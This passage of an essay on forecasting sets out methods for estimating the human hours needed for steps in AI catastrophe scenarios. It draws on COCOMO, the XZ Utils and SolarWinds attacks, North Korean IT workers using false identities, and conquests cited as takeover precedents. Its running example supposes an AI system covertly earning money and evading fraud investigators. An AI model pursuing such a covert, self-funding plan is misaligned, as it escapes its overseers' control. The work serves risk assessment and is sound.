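The range of 80 to 680 hours spans a factor of 8.5, and this width is justified because the range isn't based on measured times. Before the project's release, its lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, said in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the human times "are guesses" and that the team had no data on them. His personal guess for a different program, also of about 16,000 lines, was multiple weeks, and he called it extremely speculative.

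Software engineers can check a guess like this against the length of the program. The best-known formula for doing so is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. Course slides from RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, give its basic form as

E = a × L^b

where E is the labour in person-months, L is the length in thousands of lines, and a and b come from a statistical fit to past projects. The University of Waterloo's *Constructive Cost Model COCOMO* recommends a = 2.4 and b = 1.05 for small, stable projects of 2,000 to 50,000 lines with little innovation. For 16,000 lines this gives

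E = 2.4 × 16^1.05 = 2.4 × 18.4 ≈ 44 person-months.

A person-month in standard COCOMO is 152 hours, according to the software vendor Softstar Systems, so the estimate is about 6,700 hours. That is ten times the top of Epoch AI's range and 84 times the bottom.

Slides from James Madison University list three other formulas published between 1977 and 1981, one of them a variant of COCOMO. For 16,000 lines of code, they give 18 to 65 person-months, or about 2,800 to 9,900 hours at 152 hours a month. Even the lowest result is four times Epoch AI's upper figure.

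Much of the gap probably comes from comparing two different jobs. COCOMO estimates the labour of developing a program for the first time. According to Epoch AI, the worker in MirrorCode gets a runnable copy of the original program, its documentation and example tests, but not the source code. The worker still has to design the program's structure, but doesn't have to decide what the program should do.

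The 6,700 hours don't include planning or writing requirements. The standard COCOMO figure covers only design, coding, integration and testing, and a COCOMO calculator at the University of Houston–Clear Lake adds planning and requirements on top of it. The rebuilder's saving must therefore come from later work. For example, the first team builds features and then changes them, or has to work out the correct result for each test, while the rebuilder can run the original to see what it does.

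A second reason for the gap is that COCOMO describes a team. Its formula for calendar time, 2.5 × E^0.38, gives about ten and a half months for this program, which implies an average of four people. They have to divide up the work, explain it to one another and fix the places where their parts don't fit together. A single engineer avoids most of this. The exponent of 1.05 in the effort formula accounts for only a small part of this overhead. Sixteen separate programs of 1,000 lines would take 38 person-months, six fewer than one program of 16,000. The formula's multiplier of 2.4 includes any overhead that small projects also have.

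The tools have changed too. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* proposed a new version of COCOMO because organisations had adopted ways of building software that the existing cost models didn't match well. Engineers now have languages with large built-in libraries and can run thousands of tests in minutes. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from tools, from teamwork or from having a working original.

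Dividing the lines by the hours gives a rough check on both estimates. COCOMO implies 2.4 finished lines an hour. Epoch AI's upper figure of 17 weeks implies about 24, and its lower figure of two weeks implies 200, or one line every 18 seconds for ten working days. An engineer might need fewer lines than the original, but 200 an hour still looks too fast for someone who also has to discover how more than 40 commands behave, so the upper half of Epoch AI's range seems more plausible than the lower half.

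For a step that involves copying an original the worker can test against, hundreds of hours per 16,000 lines is therefore a reasonable starting point. For a first version with no original to copy, thousands of hours is a safer one. In both cases, the estimator has to guess the length of a program that hasn't been written yet. An early guess can easily be wrong by a factor of four, which changes COCOMO's estimate by a slightly larger factor. Most steps in a catastrophe scenario don't produce anything as easy to count as lines of code.

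### When a comparison fails

Some mismatches are too large to fix by adding or subtracting a few hours. If a past project covered only part of the step, as the Nth Country Experiment would for almost any scenario, the estimator needs separate comparisons for the rest. Scaling up the hours from the known part is unsafe because the missing part may need quite different work. If no past project covers the missing part, the known hours are only a minimum.

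A comparison can also fail because most of the project's labour went into running an organisation. A company with 200 employees spends many hours on hiring, meetings, payroll and approvals. A group of AI copies might need little of this, or might need a kind of coordination that no company has tried. COCOMO gives some idea of how much large projects can distort an estimate. For large, innovative projects under severe constraints, the University of Waterloo gives an exponent of 1.20, which means each line of a million-line program takes about four times as much labour as each line of a 1,000-line program. If the project's records separate technical from administrative work, the estimator can subtract the administration and add back whatever coordination the step needs. Without such records, a smaller project with a similar result is usually a better choice.

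Because tools change, the best comparisons come from the years just before AI assistants became common, when ordinary tools were already close to today's. People on more recent projects often have AI assistants, which the reference worker does not. On the podcast, Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled his speed at developing benchmarks, though he felt very uncertain and said that people seem to be bad at judging this. If he was right, the hours from a project like his would have to be doubled to estimate the time for unaided work. Using only earlier projects still leaves plenty of remote work to compare, since people were making a living from online freelancing well before 2022.

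### The example step

For the example step, the estimator would look for small remote businesses that started without clients and earned at least $120,000 in their first year. The three businesses below are invented, like every other input to this example. Each lasted exactly 12 months, and each full-time worker counts as 2,000 hours a year.

| Invented business | Staffing | Recorded hours | Removed: taxes, office and hiring | Added: replacing closed accounts | Adjusted hours |
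|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two people full time | 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 4,400 |
| B | One full time, one half-time | 3,000 | 200 | 600 | 3,400 |
| C | Three people full time | 6,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 6,300 |

A range can be calculated from the natural logarithms of the adjusted figures, using their average, m, and their standard deviation, s. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the 80% range for one more project of the same kind runs from e^(m − cs) to e^(m + cs). The multiplier c is larger when there are fewer projects, because m and s are then less certain. It is 2.18 for three projects and 1.68 for five, and it falls towards 1.28 as the number grows.

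Here e^m is about 4,600 hours and s is 0.31, so the range is 2,300 to 8,900 hours, within a factor of about two of the estimate. The hours for the businesses ranged only from 3,400 to 6,300.

Even this range is too narrow, because the three businesses had bank accounts and legal identities, and the AI system has neither. The added hours are meant to cover that difference, but the flat 20% used to calculate them is a guess. If closed accounts doubled the recorded hours instead, the estimate would rise from 4,600 to about 7,900. The spread between the businesses would hardly change, because the same adjustment applies to all three, so the spread can't reveal an error in that adjustment. The estimator should therefore repeat the calculation with a low and a high value for the added hours, and report a range that covers both results.

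The estimator also has to use this procedure to find the second number in the description, the working time of the longest indivisible part. For this step, that part is probably the planning, so the estimator needs to know how many hours each owner spent deciding what to sell, when to drop a client and what to do after losing one. Freelancers often track the hours they bill, but few track the hours they spend thinking about the business, so the estimator would probably have to ask the owners to estimate those hours from memory.

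## Estimating from the length of past campaigns

Few ordinary projects resemble a step in which people have to hide from investigators or defeat an opponent. The closest human precedents are *campaigns*, sustained efforts by a group against people who would stop them if they could. Outsiders can often tell when a campaign began and ended, because its first and last actions leave traces, but they rarely learn how many people took part or how much time those people spent on it. Nobody publishes the kind of staffing record for a spying operation that Frank published for the Nth Country Experiment.

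### From calendar time to hours

The conversion is

hours = calendar years × people × share of their time × hours per working year.

At 2,000 working hours a year, one person who spends a fifth of their time on a three-year campaign puts in 3 × 1 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 1,200 hours. Ten people working on it full time put in 60,000. An outsider who knows only that the campaign lasted three years can't tell which of these happened.

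Much of a campaign's calendar time is spent waiting for a reply, for a target to install something, or for a stranger to start trusting the people running it. Those people can run other campaigns in the meantime, and working harder may not shorten the wait.

To find which term adds the most uncertainty, the estimator divides each term's high value by its low value. The product of these ratios is the ratio of the high estimate to the low one. If the length of a covert campaign is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the working year by 1.5 (2,000 or 3,000 hours), the headcount by 10 and the share of time by 10, the high estimate is 225 times the low one. Learning the exact dates would reduce this ratio only to 150, while learning the headcount would reduce it to 22.5. Headcount and share of time are usually the terms that outsiders don't know.

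### XZ Utils

In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor (a secret way into a computer) in XZ Utils, a data compression program that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution to the project to 29 October 2021 and the public disclosure of the backdoor to 29 March 2024. The two dates are two years and five months (2.42 years) apart.

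Nobody has established how many people ran the campaign. LWN, a Linux news site, calls Jia Tan a probable alias for a "person or persons unknown". At least three other names that appear to be fake were also used to support the campaign. Two were used to complain that the project was too slow to accept contributions, and a third was used to supply code and later to urge a Linux distribution to adopt the compromised version. One person could have used all four names, or there could have been a team behind each one.

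| Assumption | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One person, a tenth of their time | 2.42 × 1 × 0.1 × 2,000 | About 480 |
| One person, a quarter of their time | 2.42 × 1 × 0.25 × 2,000 | About 1,200 |
| One person full time | 2.42 × 1 × 1 × 2,000 | About 4,800 |
| Five people full time | 2.42 × 5 × 1 × 2,000 | About 24,000 |

The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the dates. The timeline gives some reason to prefer the lower rows, at least for the early months. Jia Tan sent the second contribution a month after the first, and by 22 April 2022, nearly six months after the first, the project's maintainer had accepted only four. But the maintainer wrote that Jia Tan had also been helping him in private. Neither that help nor the work of preparing the backdoor left a public trace.

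An estimator can do a little better by splitting the campaign into phases. Jia Tan contributed occasionally for the first 11 months, helped run the project and publish its releases for the next 17, and spent the last month as an attacker racing against other people's changes to Linux. If one person spent a tenth of their working time on the first phase, half on the second and all of it on the third, the total is about 1,800 hours. Those shares are guesses, but a part-time software maintainer's weekly work is easier to guess than an average over the whole campaign.

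The ordinary maintenance counts towards the total working time, because Jia Tan used it to gain the maintainer's trust. The need for that trust also explains why the campaign took so long. Five people working full time could not have gained it five times as fast, so the length of the campaign is weak evidence that it required much labour.

### SolarWinds

There is a public estimate of how many people worked on the SolarWinds campaign, but outsiders disagree about it. The attackers, whom US officials identified as Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. In CBS News' *SolarWinds*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had asked itself how many engineers had probably worked on the attacks and concluded "certainly more than 1,000". At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary*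 (2021), he put the number at 1,000 or more very skilled engineers and said Microsoft had reached it by analysing all the engineering steps it had seen.

The security specialist Robert Graham replied on his blog, Errata Security (2021), that the true number was probably below 100. He took Microsoft's figure to mean how many of its own engineers it would need to replicate the attacks. In his experience, a large company needs about ten times the original effort to copy something, because the copy has to meet a specification, while the first author can build whatever works. He had written a popular program in about six months, and code analysis tools estimated that replicating it would cost several million dollars. The technology writer Gruber (2021) imagined a team small enough to fit in a car, though he claimed no knowledge of the case.

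According to testimony at the hearing, a dry run took place in October 2019 and the discovery came 14 months later, in December 2020. The table assumes that everyone worked full time throughout and that the car held five people.

| Source of the headcount | People | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,000 | About 2.3 million |
| Errata Security | 100 | About 230,000 |
| Gruber | 5 | About 12,000 |

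None of them gave the share of time each person spent on the campaign, which matters as much as the headcount. If Microsoft's 1,000 engineers had each contributed one month, the total would be 167,000 hours, less than 100 people working full time would contribute in a year.

Graham's factor of ten is a rule of thumb with no data behind it, and Smith said he was estimating how many people had worked on the attacks, not how many Microsoft would need. But Microsoft could only infer the number from what it saw, and Smith told the senators that only the attacker knew everything the attacker had done.

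Part of the disagreement may be about scope. According to CBS News, the attackers rewrote 4,032 lines of the SolarWinds product. The COCOMO formula from the previous section gives about 1,600 hours for a program of that length, which about five people could complete in two months. But the attackers then went further into a smaller group of victims, about 60 by Microsoft's count and 100 by the government's, and used separate infrastructure for each. If Microsoft's engineers were counting all of that work, their figure of 1,000 people comes to 10 to 17 per victim, which is much less surprising. A figure for the whole campaign would therefore overstate the hours needed for a single intrusion.

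The start date is also uncertain. The attackers must have worked for some time before the dry run, and Kevin Mandia, who headed the security company that discovered the breach, described SolarWinds as one episode in a decades-long campaign. The attackers presumably learned things in their earlier operations that a newcomer would still have to learn.

### A ceiling on one person's work

Calendar time is more useful for the other number an estimator needs, the length of the longest indivisible part. If one person has to keep that part in their head from beginning to end, it can't take longer than the hours one person can work during the campaign, however many people took part. For XZ Utils, this ceiling is about 4,800 hours. For SolarWinds, it is about 2,300 hours from the dry run onwards, plus whatever time came before, and it doesn't depend on the disputed figure of 1,000 engineers.

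This is only an upper bound, and the true figure could be a small fraction of it. The people who ran the campaign may also have been faster than the reference worker, and may have prepared for months before anyone could see them. But a forecaster who claims that a comparable step contains an indivisible part of 20,000 hours would have to explain how anyone finished it in two and a half years.

### The conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

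Some precedents for a whole takeover come from military history. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo described three European commanders who quickly conquered large parts of the world with small forces. He argued that an AI system might similarly take over with only modest advantages in technology and cunning.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men and began his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521. If each man worked 2,000 hours a year, the campaign to that point took about 2 million hours. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and took seven years, from 1506 to 1513, to carry out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. At the same rate, that is 14 million hours.

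The calculation becomes less reliable for Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca, because the total depends on when the conquest ended. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. If the conquest ended within a year, when he held the emperor and was giving orders through him, it took about 340,000 hours. But Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572. Counting 168 men for all 40 years gives 13 million hours, although the men involved changed over that time.

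The estimate for Cortés depends heavily on whether it includes his local allies. By the final assault he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. If each ally served for one working month, they contributed 13 to 33 million hours, many times what the Spaniards contributed over two years. Leaving the allies out makes little sense, because the conquest depended on them. It is also unclear which hours count as work for a soldier who is marching, besieged or asleep in enemy territory.

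Better records would not solve the main difficulty, which is that a task has a length on METR's scale only if the reference worker, a competent professional new to the job, can finish it. Nobody can say how long such a worker would need to conquer an empire, and it is plausible that they never would. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training in its use would have conquered Mexico. He credits the conquerors' experience and diplomacy as well as their weapons. If he is right, another 500 people could have worked just as many hours and failed.

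The main objection to the essay, raised by commenters, was that European diseases had done most of the damage, not technology or strategy. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, and also struck Cortés's allies. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that small forces can win, but disease still makes an estimate of hours less reliable. Even on Kokotajlo's account, Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war, which both weakened the Incas without any Spanish labour. An attacker without those advantages would have needed more hours, and nobody can calculate how many more.

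The conquests are therefore evidence about calendar time and the size of the starting force. An estimator should leave the hours blank.

### The example step

The example step has a much closer precedent. North Korea sends computer specialists abroad to earn money by working remotely under false identities, because sanctions bar them from working openly for American companies. Like the AI system in the example, they have to find employers, get paid and avoid discovery.

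In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of 14 North Koreans, prosecutors alleged that two companies, one based in China and one in Russia, employed at least 130 such workers and generated at least $88 million between April 2017 and March 2023. The department's press release, *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*, repeats these figures and adds that an indictment is merely an allegation. If all 130 worked for the full six years,

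$88 million ÷ (130 × 6) ≈ $113,000 per worker-year.

The step's description sets the computing bill at $120,000, an invented figure. At the average of $113,000 a year, one worker would need about 1.06 years, or 2,100 hours, to earn it. A bill of $200,000, also invented, would take about 3,500 hours. The indictment provides a rough check on the average, because the companies' leader expected every worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month. At exactly that rate, 130 workers would have earned $94 million in six years.

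The estimate of 2,100 hours is about half the 4,000 in the step's description because it uses $113,000 a year, or $56 per hour worked, while the description's invented rates come to $30 per hour once unpaid time is included. The calculation leaves out several things, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it.

| Assumption | Revenue per person-year | Hours for $120,000 | Hours for $200,000 |
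|---|---|---|---|
| 130 people throughout, all revenue from work | $113,000 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| Turnover: 65 people at a time on average | $226,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| A fifth of the revenue came from extortion | $90,000 | 2,700 | 4,400 |
| One uncounted helper or manager for every two workers | $75,000 | 3,200 | 5,300 |
| 2,000 people instead of 130 | $7,300 | 33,000 | 55,000 |

Every changed assumption in the table is invented to illustrate a real kind of error. Turnover matters because prosecutors counted 130 workers in total but didn't claim that all of them were there from start to finish. If the average number at any one time was below 130, each worker-year earned more and the step takes fewer hours.

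Extortion, by contrast, makes the $88 million too high. Some workers threatened to publish an employer's confidential information unless it paid them, and prosecutors included the proceeds in the total without giving the amount. The estimator should subtract this income, because the step's success test counts only money for work that clients accepted. The sums were small in the three cases where the indictment gives a figure. Two employers refused demands for $10,000 and about $2,200, and another paid $2,730.

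Organisational support could easily be the largest omission. The workers had managers, a supply of stolen identities, and paid helpers in the United States who attended interviews and looked after company laptops. Two workers agreed to pay one helper about $1,000 a week to impersonate an employee. The job lasted about four months and brought in $59,000, so the helper's share would have been roughly 30%. Another worker secretly passed his work to other people, whose hours nobody recorded. An AI system on its own would have to do all this work or pay for it.

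The last row takes its worker count from ABC News' *North Korean nationals indicted in scheme using IT workers to funnel money*, which attributes the $88 million to a scheme involving thousands of workers. Taking "thousands" as 2,000 raises the estimate more than fifteenfold. The Justice Department's figures are the ones to use, because its press release ties the 130 workers and the $88 million to the same two companies, and mentions thousands of workers only when describing North Korea's programme as a whole. An estimator who had read only the news report could have made this mistake without noticing.

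Prosecutors also described individual jobs, which suggest that an average could be very misleading. One job paid $148,000 over 43 months, or about $3,400 a month. Another paid $95,000 over six months, or about $16,000 a month, and the man who held it drew a salary from a second employer the whole time. Two others ended within three weeks. Since one person could hold two jobs at once, the length of a job is a poor guide to the hours spent on it.

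The management structure gives a rough starting point for estimating the longest indivisible part. Nine of the 14 defendants were managers, who set targets, supervised workers and moved people between roles. Nine full-time managers for 130 workers is about 140 hours of management per worker-year, not far from the 200 hours of planning assumed in the step's description. The true figure was probably higher, since the indictment mentions other managers whom it doesn't name and each worker must have done some planning as well. A lone AI system also couldn't spread one plan over 130 workers. But the managers spent some of their time motivating people, including with contests to see who could earn the most, which copies of an AI system may not need.

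### Which campaigns become known

All of these figures come from campaigns that somebody discovered or whose success was obvious. Groups that tried something similar but gave up after six months, or that succeeded and were never found, have usually left no record.

Leaving out failed attempts makes a step seem to take less labour than it does. Suppose 50 people each spend 500 hours trying to win the trust of a different software project, and one succeeds. Investigators would later reconstruct a 500-hour campaign, but the one success took 25,000 hours of labour in total, and someone trying to repeat it would have a 2% chance of success rather than 50%. Nobody knows whether the people behind Jia Tan approached other projects first. Graham thinks this kind of luck was central to SolarWinds. In his view, the attackers used each lucky result to reach the next, and the chain would be almost impossible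 to repeat. METR also bases its task times on successful attempts only, but it recruits the participants and can see how many fail.

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his conquerors. He answered that three such victories from one small region and period could hardly be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third example before looking for one and finding Afonso. This is better than choosing three cases at will, but he was still looking for another success. An estimate depends more on his further claim that the conquistadors had few failures, and supporting that claim would require a list of failed expeditions.

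Undetected successes could bias the estimated hours in either direction. Known campaigns would understate the hours if the groups that escaped detection spent more time hiding, and overstate them if those groups were smaller. Detection sometimes depends on chance. According to The Intercept (2024), an engineer found the XZ backdoor by accident, about five weeks after Jia Tan planted it. Senators at the SolarWinds hearing wondered whether that operation would still have been running if one security company hadn't investigated an oddity in its own network.

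Discovery also cuts campaigns short. The XZ Utils attempt was stopped, so its hours are at best a minimum for a step that succeeds. In the case of the North Korean workers, an FBI official called the two companies "just the tip of the iceberg". If the workers who stayed hidden earned more per hour than those who were caught, $113,000 a year is too low for a competent worker and 2,100 hours is too many. If investigators found these companies because they earned so much, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

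## Asking experts how long a step would take

Past projects and campaigns provide little evidence about how long the longest indivisible part of the example step would take, because hardly anyone records planning time. People who have done similar work may still be able to estimate it. Asking them takes little effort and works for any step that someone can describe. Researchers already get the human times for most of their long tasks this way. The main difficulty is knowing how far off the estimates are likely to be.

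### Whom to ask and what to ask

The best people to ask are those who have done the most similar real work. For the example step, these are freelancers who started without clients and fraud investigators who close the kind of accounts the AI system would need. The estimator needs both groups because a freelancer may never have lost an account, and an investigator may never have had to find a client. General technical knowledge is a poor substitute for this experience. Sean Peters, a software engineer who estimated human times for several hundred cybersecurity tasks in 2025, relied more on AI help as the tasks became longer and more complex.

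Each expert reads the written description of the step and estimates how long it would take the reference worker, rather than the expert. For example, an investigator with 15 years' experience should picture a competent newcomer on the first day of the project.

The estimator then asks for three numbers separately: a low value that the true time has a 10% chance of falling below, a high value it has a 10% chance of exceeding, and a middle value that is as likely to be too high as too low. The low and high values come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it.

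It also helps to ask whether the reference worker could finish the step at all. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades tasks by the experience they require, from some technical background to more than ten years in cybersecurity. If only a specialist with ten years' experience could finish a step, an estimate that it would take them 300 hours doesn't apply to a reference worker with five years' experience.

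The estimator should first test the experts on tasks with known times. METR has made about 15% of its tasks public, and those with timed baselines could be used for software steps. Freelancers could be tested on fixed-price jobs with logged hours. If an expert's ranges are well judged, about eight in ten should contain the recorded time. Such an expert would score five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time, so a score that low is a good reason to widen the ranges. A high score is a weaker reason to trust them, because someone can be good at estimating ten-hour jobs and bad at estimating a year of work.

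### Letting the experts revise

Once everyone has answered in private, the estimator shows the group all the numbers and the reasons for them, and each expert may then change their answer. This is the core of the Delphi method, which traditionally keeps the experts anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The similar IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has the experts talk to one another between two private rounds. Both methods are meant to spread information that only some of the experts had, and neither requires the experts to agree at the end.

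Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a modified Delphi study to estimate how much AI would increase the risk from one type of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion of disputed points between rounds. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each would attack, the chance of success and the damage, but not the hours of work.

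Some of the results are still relevant to estimating hours. The experts disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Working time also has no upper limit, so an estimator should expect wide disagreement about it. The experts also disagreed more when judging the effect of AI systems that could do harder tasks. Their confidence in assessing their own uncertainty varied greatly, so one expert's 80% range may mean something quite different from another's.

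The estimator averages the logarithms of the middle values and converts the result back to a time, which is how METR combines several timed baselines for one task. This method treats answers of half and double the true time as equally large errors, whereas an ordinary average depends mostly on the highest answers.

Suppose five experts estimate the longest indivisible part of the example step. The people and all their answers, in hours, are invented.

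| Invented expert | First middle value | Main reason | Revised low | Revised middle | Revised high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance translator | 60 | Keeps notes that a stand-in could use | 30 | 80 | 250 |
| Freelance programmer | 150 | Took months to learn which work to offer | 50 | 150 | 400 |
| Agency owner | 40 | New staff take over clients within days | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Fraud investigator | 600 | Only someone who remembers earlier account closures can understand the next one | 100 | 400 | 1,500 |
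| Payments analyst | 300 | The checks change often, so old notes mislead | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

The discussion cut the ratio between the highest and lowest middle values from 15 to just under 7. It hardly changed the combined estimate, which went from about 145 hours to about 154. The ordinary average of the revised values is 198 hours.

Combining the low and high values in the same way gives a range of about 50 to 500 hours. This is too narrow because it reflects how unsure each expert is but not how much the experts disagree. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing many random values from each expert's distribution and pooling them. Doing the same here, and treating each expert's error as a bell curve on the log scale, gives pooled values whose middle 80% runs from about 35 to 700 hours.

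The three people who sell remote work gave lower estimates (60 to 150 hours) than the two who look for fraud (300 and 400 hours). The two groups seem to disagree about whether a stranger could understand an account closure from written notes, and averaging their estimates won't settle that. The estimator could ask both groups for real cases in which a new person took over after several closures, and ask how long that person needed to catch up.

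### How far off the estimates are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a March 2026 analysis in which METR examined how much error there was in the human times behind its time horizons. Those times are a mixture of timed baselines and researchers' estimates.

For some tasks, METR had both a researcher's estimate of the time needed and the times of people who later completed the task. It compared the two, treating the timed baselines as the truth. It also measured how much the baselines varied on tasks that more than one person had completed. For each of these tasks, it took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as its best guess at the true length and looked at how far individual times fell from it.

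METR assumed that the errors were *lognormal*. This means that the error multiplies the true time instead of adding to it, and that the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. The spread of that curve is *sigma*, which has nothing to do with the S-shaped function σ in METR's formula for time horizons. On any bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 times the spread of the centre. Converting back from logarithms, 80% of estimates should therefore fall within a factor of

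k = e^(1.28 × sigma)

of the true time, which means between the true time divided by k and the true time multiplied by k. METR found a sigma of 1.05 for researchers' estimates, so k is e^1.34, or about 3.8. For single timed attempts sigma was 0.78, which gives about 2.7. METR rounds these to 4 and 3. The table applies the same calculation to other percentages, and to the average of four timed attempts, whose sigma is half that of a single attempt.

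| Source of the time | Sigma | 50% fall within a factor of | 80% fall within a factor of | 95% fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Average of four timed attempts | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The estimates were more accurate than one might expect. If two researchers' errors were unrelated, the average of their estimates would be about as accurate as timing one person doing the task. Timing one person gives only a rough idea of how long a task takes, because people work at very different speeds.

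But the results don't justify much confidence in a single estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives bounds of 0.7 and 1.5 times an estimate. With the sigma of 1.05 that METR measured, the true time would fall between those bounds only about 28% of the time. Sigma would have to be about 0.3 for the bounds to contain the true time 80% of the time. With METR's sigma, the 80% range around the invented estimate of 154 hours is about 40 to 590 hours.

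Asking several experts should reduce the error, but by less than it may seem. If each expert has the same sigma and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the sigma of the average of n experts is

sigma × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If five experts' errors were unrelated, the average of their estimates would have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true time. But experts who read the same description and have never seen anyone do the step will probably share many errors, and may, for example, all overlook the same piece of work. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, which is a guess, the factor is 2.8, and even an unlimited number of experts would only reduce it to 2.6.

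METR's figure of 1.05 could be somewhat too high as a measure of how badly people estimate, because the timed baselines contain errors of their own and METR doesn't say whether it subtracted them. If it didn't, and each task had only one timed attempt, the researchers' own sigma would be about 0.7, or a factor of 2.5.

For steps in a catastrophe scenario, though, the figure is much more likely to be too low. METR's researchers estimated tasks that they could inspect, with a fixed starting point and a test of success, whereas a scenario step exists only as a description. The comparison also excludes tasks that nobody finished, because they had no measured time, and those may well be the tasks that the researchers misjudged most.

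METR's tasks were also short, none longer than 30 hours. The example step takes about 4,000 hours with its assumed figures, more than 130 times as long. METR found no clear sign that the spread in people's times varied from task to task, which is some reason to apply the same factor to somewhat longer tasks. Nobody has checked whether the factor holds for months of work. The percentage error could be smaller for work that long, because overestimates of some parts cancel underestimates of others, or much larger, because the expert has more chances to leave something out.

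I would treat a factor of four as the narrowest reasonable 80% range for one expert's estimate of a scenario step. For a step that takes months, raising sigma to 1.5 would widen the range to a factor of about seven. The 1.5 is only a judgement, and anyone who uses it should say so.

### How few long tasks anyone has timed

More timed baselines for long tasks would help settle how the error changes with length, but very few exist. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, which increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The number of these with measured times fell from six to five, so their share dropped from 43% to 16%. The other 26 have only estimates, and METR suspects that many of those are too high.

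METR also revised its time estimates for 26 of its existing tasks, and for half of those it changed the task's definition too. Researchers could try these tasks themselves and still had to correct their estimates, so an estimate for a scenario step will probably need correcting as well.

AISI has a similar shortage in cybersecurity. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts completed over a third of AISI's narrow tasks under timed conditions, where each narrow task tests a single skill. The times for the rest are expert estimates, which AISI says could be too high or too low. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has only a few timed baselines for those six.

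Comparing a long step with a time horizon may therefore depend on expert judgement twice, because experts estimate the hours for the step and have also estimated most of the human times that determine a long horizon. If both sets of estimates are too high by the same factor, the errors cancel. Equal errors are less likely when freelancers and fraud investigators estimate the step and software researchers estimate the benchmark tasks.

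Such estimates can easily change. Between March and April 2026, AISI raised its estimate of how long a human expert would need for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, by 43%. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from March, gives 14 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, gives 20. Neither the April post nor AISI's later post on open models, which repeats the figure of roughly 20 hours, explains the change. AISI may have altered the simulation, consulted different experts or counted more of the work.

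An increase of 43% is small next to METR's factor of four, and the estimates before and after it could both be reasonable for the same task. But a reader can't tell whether the task became longer or somebody changed their mind. Publishing the hours for each of the 32 steps would show which happened.

AISI must have had such a breakdown, because the March abstract equates the best AI run, which completed 22 steps, with about six of the 14 hours. That run finished 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated work. The 22 steps average 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten average 48. Anyone who assumed that all steps take equally long would have credited the AI with almost ten hours of work instead of six. For a scenario step, the estimator should likewise keep the hours for each part and record why an expert changes any of them.

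### Competition times as a substitute

Competitions provide measured times without the cost of hiring anyone. In 2025, Peters applied METR's method to cybersecurity, using 552 tasks from five collections. For 40 of them, which came from international competitions, he could find out how long the first successful team had taken. The longest time was 25 hours.

Peters estimated a few tasks by hand, had the AI model Claude Opus 4 estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. For the two collections of student competition tasks, he used the 40 tasks as reference points, so any error in the competition times would have carried over to many of the other estimates.

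One commenter objected that the winning time is the fastest in a group, not the time a typical expert would need. METR's figures suggest how large this error could be. If 100 people attempt a task independently and their times have a sigma of 0.78, the fastest will typically need about a seventh of the median time. With ten people, the fastest will need about a third. Competitors also aren't a random sample of professionals and may be faster to begin with.

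A winning time is also calendar time, not working time. A team of four that submits the answer after 25 hours may have spent 100 hours on it in total, or only five if one member solved it alone after the team had finished other problems.

Peters accepted the objection about speed and thought it might explain much of the surprising gap between his result and METR's. The best AI models in his study had a time horizon of six minutes, while METR had found about an hour for software tasks. If every human time in his data were five times too short, the true horizon would be 30 minutes, because the horizon is proportional to the task times. He also thought cybersecurity tasks might be harder for AI, since one wrong move can ruin an attempt without any sign of what went wrong.

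A winning time is most useful as a lower bound on the calendar time a very good team would need for a scenario step. Estimating working time from it requires knowing the team's size and how many teams tried.

### Ten professionals

In a follow-up post, Peters proposed replacing most of the AI-assisted estimates by paying a security expert to estimate the times, then reconciling the answers with competition results where those existed. The project grew into Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. Peters told his funders that its 2026 study drew on ten security professionals. The group's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills and asked for real data on times.

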